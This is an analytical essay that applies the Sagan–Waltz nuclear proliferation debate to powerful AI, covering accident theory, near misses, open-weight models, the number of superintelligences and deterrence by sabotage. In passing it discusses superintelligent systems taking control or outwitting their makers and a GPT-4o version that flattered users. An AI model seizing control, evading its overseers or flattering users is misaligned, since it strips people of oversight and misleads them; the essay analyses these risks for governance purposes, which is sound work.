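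China is a better case for Waltz. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and did not have a secure second-strike force until the early 1980s, yet nobody attacked it. Both superpowers considered attacking, but each was deterred partly by the other. American officials in the 1960s feared that the Soviets would retaliate for an attack on China, and in 1969 the Soviet leadership held back partly because the United States had alerted its nuclear forces. A new nuclear state may be less safe before it has a secure second-strike force if it lacks a powerful ally, or a rival of its enemy strong enough to deter an attack.

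Sagan noticed that Pakistani road crews had repeated a Soviet mistake by building unusually wide turns that showed where the missiles were. He also warned in 2001 that Indian officers were planning to bomb Pakistani air bases in a conventional war without considering that Pakistan, afraid of losing its nuclear weapons, might use them. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan responded with only conventional weapons. This is some evidence against his warning, but it is limited because the war lasted only four days.

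### Accidents and unauthorized use

Sagan's third requirement is that nuclear weapons do not go off by accident and that nobody fires them without authorization from the top. Following Perrow, he argues that the backups, learning and safety culture that high reliability theorists rely on can each fail or even make things worse.

A backup makes a system more complicated, and one event may disable both the backup and the original. Learning depends on people reporting mistakes, but it is easier for leaders to blame the operator than to change the procedure, and operators who know this keep quiet. A strong culture can make people so loyal that they ignore outside critics and cover up failures to protect the organization's reputation.

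Sagan's best example of a dangerous backup is the bomber patrol over Thule in Greenland. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union was developing missiles that could reach the United States, so the Americans built a warning radar at Thule and planned to launch their bombers as soon as it detected an attack. But a dead radar link could mean either a broken line or a Soviet strike on the base. The air defence command therefore installed sensors at Thule to report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own check, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to see whether the base was still there. The bomber was part of the airborne alert force, so it carried thermonuclear bombs.

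Nobody seems to have considered what would happen if the bomber crashed on the base and one of its bombs went off. The radar would go dead, the sensors would detect a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would not answer, so all the checks would falsely confirm a Soviet attack.

If a hypothetical warning system had three independent checks, each with a one in a thousand chance of giving a false signal, all three would be wrong together one time in a billion. If a single crash with a one in 100,000 chance of happening could trigger all three, that risk would be about 10,000 times higher.

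A B-52 on this patrol did crash near Thule in January 1968. None of its four bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but the crash contaminated the area with plutonium. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) notes that this did not happen until seven years after another B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and nearly caused a hydrogen bomb to explode. After 1968, Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

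Sagan found other kinds of failure in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles. On October 26 officers launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. No one had asked how Soviet intelligence would interpret the launch if it knew the other nine carried warheads.

During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their new Minuteman missiles so they could launch them on their own, a serious violation of the safety rules. During the investigation afterward, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

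On October 28 the air defence command, NORAD, heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. An operator had put a training tape of a simulated attack into a live radar system. The officers discovered the mistake only when no explosion followed.

The military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and it repeated similar risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973. This is a problem for Waltz, who argues that nuclear weapons will be safe because their owners have an incentive to take care. The United States had a strong incentive to avoid an accidental war in October 1962, and its officers were probably trying hard to do so. The officers at Malmstrom may well have thought they were strengthening deterrence.

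But backups often worked. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the force of the Goldsboro crash carried out arming steps that normally needed a person. One switch still prevented the bomb that came closest to exploding from detonating, although the switch was itself highly vulnerable. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* covers four later false alarms from warning systems, and in three of them separate satellite sensors helped officers decide that no attack was under way. A history of weapons safety published by the Archive describes long efforts by American experts to find design flaws and tighten controls, so the organizations did learn, at least about the hardware.

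### New nuclear states and the missile of 2022

Waltz asked why new nuclear states should have more trouble controlling their weapons than the old ones did. Sagan answered that their weapons may be cruder, that secret programmes escape outside criticism, and that unrest at home may put bases at risk. Neighbouring nuclear states also have less time to check a warning. India and Pakistan had only minutes from the start, while the superpowers had hours in the age of bombers, then about half an hour, and faced warnings of under ten minutes only after decades of practice.

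A leader who fears that the first strike will kill him may also let junior commanders fire on their own. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorized officers to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. They could have taken a loss of communications alone as a sign of such an attack.

On March 9, 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India took two days to publicly admit the mistake. It first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and in August it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

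When India mistakenly fired a missile at Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan did not fire back, as Waltz would have expected. But that month was quiet, and the same mistake would have been much more dangerous in early 2002, when both armies had mobilized and Pakistan was expecting an attack. India uses this missile for conventional strikes, so the accident provides little direct evidence about its nuclear weapons. It does show that a nuclear state can fire a missile at its rival by mistake. India was also slow to explain the launch, even though the two governments had hotlines for that purpose.

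### What decades of near misses can prove

No accident has ever led to a nuclear war, which is the obvious objection to Sagan's argument. This record is good evidence that the yearly risk is not very high, but it cannot show that the risk is low enough. The world has had at least two nuclear states for 77 years. If the risk of an accidental nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46%. The record is therefore only weak evidence against a 1% yearly risk, which would give about a 40% chance of such a war in the next 50 years. A yearly risk of 4% or more looks unlikely, because the chance of avoiding such a war for this long would have been less than 5%.

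Near misses are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because counting them does not show how likely each was to end in war. Suppose there were ten serious ones. If each had a one in ten chance of ending in war, the world was lucky, because the chance of avoiding war in all ten was only 35%. If each had a one in a thousand chance, avoiding war was almost certain. The risk in each case depended on how many safeguards were left and whether the same mistake could have defeated them all. Very few seem to have been left at Goldsboro. Many probably remained at NORAD, since a Soviet attack was unlikely to begin with a single missile heading for Tampa.

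The count of near misses is also unreliable. Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, a list that relies heavily on Sagan's book, warns that many false alarms on both sides probably remain secret or unreported. The known near misses still show that a strong interest in safety is not enough to produce it. They refute Waltz's claim that incentives are enough to ensure safety, but not his belief that accidental nuclear war is very unlikely.

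### Smaller arsenals, kept apart

Sagan's advice that the large powers should copy the small, separated arsenals of some new nuclear states follows from his theory of accidents. A small arsenal is less complicated. If the warheads are stored apart from the missiles, a false alarm or a rogue officer cannot start a war in ten minutes, and there is time to find the cause of a false alarm, such as a training tape.

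Sagan was wary of giving new nuclear states too much help. He favoured sharing advice on guarding and storing weapons, but not on putting warheads on missiles or moving assembled weapons, because a government that felt safe doing these things might do them more often.

Sagan cannot dismiss the danger that an enemy will find and destroy the stored warheads as easily as Waltz can, because Sagan had argued that armies give away their hiding places. India has meanwhile been moving away from storing warheads separately from their missiles. It now sends missile submarines to sea and has developed missiles in sealed canisters, which make it practical to keep the warheads attached in peacetime.

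## Applying the debate to powerful AI

People who write about AI often draw lessons from nuclear history and make arguments similar to Waltz's and Sagan's, but they seem to rarely use the Sagan–Waltz debate directly. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to the nuclear past for advice on governing AI. They discuss subjects such as the race to build the first bomb, arms control treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The review's reference list contains nothing by Waltz or Sagan, though some of the 43 works may cite them. In one of the works, a 2019 article on military AI, Matthijs Maas warns of "normal accidents", the idea that Sagan took from Perrow.

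### Many holders or few

The founders of OpenAI made a "more may be better" argument for AI when they announced the organization in December 2015. Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI, so that no small group had overwhelming power. Sam Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, much as ordinary people together restrain criminals. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave a more specific reason in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He argued that if everybody has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

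In Waltz's terms this is mostly defence, since Zuckerberg expected the defenders to beat the criminals rather than deter them. That may work for a bank that uses AI to find flaws in its software before thieves do. It is less promising against an engineered virus, which could spread widely before anyone had developed a vaccine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that power grids and water systems often go years without software updates, so an attacker needs to find only one old flaw.

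Open models still have powerful supporters. The Trump administration endorsed them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, though according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, it did so largely because it wanted the world to adopt American AI instead of Chinese AI.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps comes closer to Waltz's reasoning in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AI matches human abilities across the board, when states do not know what their rivals have. In her view, faster and more open development would shorten that period, and the AI might help leaders foresee how a rival would react. Waltz also thought that wars come from misjudgement, and that nuclear weapons made the consequences of war easier to judge. But he wanted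 the weapons to spread slowly, while Kreps proposes faster development, and her proposal works only if rivals let each other see their progress. She concedes that a state might gain an advantage by hiding its work while others disclose theirs.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the argument to the AI systems themselves, in a draft on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Suppose each new system has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. If a single system takes control, humanity has the same chance of a good outcome. If many systems share control, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people can form alliances as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many systems, though they admit that long wars between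 the systems might kill people as bystanders.

This argument assumes that the systems go wrong independently. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one shares human values is about 88%. But if companies train all 20 in much the same way, one flaw in the method could make them all go wrong, and the chance falls towards the 10% for a single system. The warning checks at Thule were not independent either.

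Their model also suggests that a balance would be hard to reach. The leading system ends up alone if it can prepare a decisive attack before the next one has caught up and prepared a defence. If an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence takes 30, the second system survives only if it is less than 30 days behind. In an example where the lag is probably months and attacks take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. Quick spread makes a balance more likely in this model, whereas Waltz advised gradual spread.

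In the same collection as Kreps, Miles Brundage, who works on ways to verify what AI developers are doing, argues that more will be worse because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. He fears that it could end in a war that automated systems escalate before anyone can intervene, an attack on a rival who seems close to a breakthrough, a biological or cyber attack by a small group, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. If that is right, the rough equality supposed to stop any one holder from dominating also gives each of them the strongest reason to hurry.

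### Waltz's conditions

Waltz's argument depended on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, but AI spreads quickly, partly because training gets cheaper. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 five years later. Brundage expects that a model good enough to design a new pathogen will probably become accessible much faster than the world can put effective safeguards in place. Waltz wanted states to have time to learn what their new weapons could do, and with AI they may not have much. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

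Holders of powerful AI are harder to count. Only a few organizations can afford the data centres needed to train the best models, but anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model that is slightly weaker. The few leaders matter most if the danger is that one country will dominate the rest. If the danger is that somebody will make a pathogen, the risk depends on how many people have a model good enough for that, however far it is behind the best.

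Deterrence, as Waltz describes it, works on rulers who have cities and a government to lose. His reasoning therefore applies fairly well to the United States and China, but poorly to groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and propose to limit what such groups can do instead of trying to deter them.

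The threat of punishment also depends on identifying the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt attackers who expect to stay hidden. Waltz thought the risk of being blamed anyway would restrain a government, but a criminal gang would not mind if someone else took the blame. The number of suspects may also be growing. Brundage wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies already saw AI beginning to make sophisticated attacks easier.

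Waltz's argument also depends on nuclear forces that can survive an attack, and a very capable AI might learn to find them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure about this. They point out that seawater garbles a submarine's sound no matter how advanced the listener is, and that hackers cannot directly reach weapons that are not on a network. The Modern War Institute essay adds that AI would also help the side hiding its weapons, for example with underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

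But Goldstein and Salib expect that a state that merely feared losing its weapons might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Saddam Hussein's orders of 1991 were a crude version of the same idea. So AI could lead to the accident-prone arsenals that Sagan feared even if it could never find a submarine. If nuclear deterrence does hold, Goldstein and Salib think a state with much better AI might fight more proxy wars, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over them. This is close to the stability–instability paradox.

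Finally, Waltz could assume that a warhead has no aims of its own. The bomb at Goldsboro nearly exploded by accident, when a crash tripped its switches. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Deterrence is little help against such a system, because a government can threaten its owner, but the owner may not be the one choosing what it does.

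### Sagan's argument and AI companies

Sagan's argument fits AI companies fairly well. They want to avoid a disaster, but they also want revenue and a lead over their rivals, and the people inside them want their own projects to succeed. Brundage noted in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. Outside testing before a release typically lasted between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Companies may have become faster at testing with practice, but Brundage argues that they should then also have been fixing more known problems before release. OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

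AI companies also have a strong incentive to protect their secrets, but a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. Brundage cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. The US Air Force likewise had a strong incentive not to crash armed bombers, but some still crashed.

AI companies have a better chance than military organizations of learning from their own and each other's mistakes. Sagan thought that secrecy let military organizations repeat their mistakes, and his account of the incidents of 1962 came out three decades later. AI companies usually publish reports on their new models, and so many people use the models that faults like GPT-4o's flattery are noticed quickly.

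Some people argue that because competition is dangerous, a single project should build powerful AI. Simple arithmetic supports this view. If each of nine developers independently has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year is about 9%, compared with 1% for a single, equally careful developer.

But Sagan gives little reason to expect a single developer to be equally careful. Much of his most troubling evidence comes from one organization, Strategic Air Command. A government AI project with no competitors could take its time, but it would probably be secret and receive less criticism. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the first attempts to control nuclear weapons, concluded that secrecy can badly damage an organization's decision-making. If such a project lost control of its AI, nobody else would have a comparable system to help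 contain it. Rivals would also be tempted to attack the project before it finished. Sagan himself recommended smaller and safer arsenals rather than a monopoly for one state.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both the unrestricted spread of powerful AI and a monopoly on it. Like Waltz, they start from a world in which no authority protects states from one another. They argue that if one country tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, it will either lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a country that expects this may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the great powers are already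 in it.

The sabotage would begin with spying and escalate to secretly spoiling a model's training, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, then to bombing the data centre, and finally to threatening targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres would not help much, since it would add years to construction and still leave them vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

The great powers would also keep dangerous AI from everybody else. They would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, guard the parameters of the best models against theft, and have companies build in safeguards against misuse. The strategy therefore resembles Waltz's position in how it treats a few strong states, and traditional non-proliferation in how it treats everybody else.

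The resemblance to Waltz is limited, because his kind of deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state would attack a rival for growing too strong, even if the rival had attacked nobody. That is the logic of preventive war, though most of the proposed sabotage would fall well short of war. Sagan's first requirement for stable deterrence is that nobody acts on this logic while a rival is catching up, but the strategy relies on both sides being ready to do so. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly argues that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain from striking first, while this strategy would make first strikes a standing policy.

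A state might also be tempted to sabotage a rival's AI development simply to take the lead. If the best Chinese models were three months behind the best American ones, for example, an attack that delayed American developers by six months would put China ahead. Washington could hardly tell whether Beijing had attacked out of fear or to win the race.

A state would also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, which spies can count, are a poor guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing power than they expected. A breakthrough might also come too fast to detect, or in one of many scattered laboratories, and the spying itself might look like an attempt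 to steal the technology. In 1949 American aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, but a superintelligence would leave no similar physical trace.

Invented figures show how serious the problem of false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is about to achieve dominance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect this 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. A state that attacked after every alarm would then be wrong about five times out of six.

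Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment would justify a war. If both governments watched for such a moment anyway, he fears the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

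Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw some of these difficulties. They want rivals to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that could check for forbidden work without revealing secrets. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects further answers, some of them from a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Delaney notes that deterrence can work without a clear line. For example, Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Escalating in small steps also lets each side show how seriously it takes the matter and leaves time to negotiate.

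These are good answers to the complaint that the threat is vague, but they do less to address false alarms. A small cyberattack launched by mistake is much less dangerous than a mistaken missile strike, but the victim may still retaliate, and inspections would require trust that the United States and China lack. Delaney himself estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that the standoff works roughly as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which is low for something they call the default.

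The two halves of the strategy also conflict. Deterrence works best if rivals can easily spy on and damage each other's AI projects, and Delaney lists weaker security among the measures that supporters of deterrence might want. But keeping AI from terrorists requires strong security, and a company will struggle to keep criminals out of a network that Chinese intelligence can enter.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse and harden its own systems so that an attack would achieve little. Sagan and Waltz both wanted forces that can survive an attack and therefore don't invite one, and this proposal comes much closer to that. However, the threat of sabotage might stop either country from building an AI system it could not control, and Mazarr's proposal would not.

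### Whether non-proliferation fits AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to the other half of the strategy. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, so restricting it would also restrict medicine, banking and ordinary software. AI also doesn't depend on any ingredient as easy to control as plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them with machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have already got large numbers into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn would rather govern AI through standards for each use, as is done for aviation and drugs.

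This is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of AI in general, but a weaker one against restricting particular abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves favour wide release of technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and would hold back only those that could cause a catastrophe and mainly help attackers. An AI that can design a pathogen could belong in that group even if one that reads X-rays does not. But the same model may do both, and once its parameters are public, users can often remove the safeguards that block the dangerous use. Chip controls may still delay the spread of such abilities, as Horowitz and Kahn accept, though the falling cost of training limits how long.

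Horowitz and Kahn also observe that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This makes Waltz's claim that arms races are pointless once each side has a small nuclear force hard to apply to AI. A country with mediocre AI cannot be sure it has enough. Unless its nuclear weapons or some other threat can make up for its weaker AI, it has good reason to keep racing.
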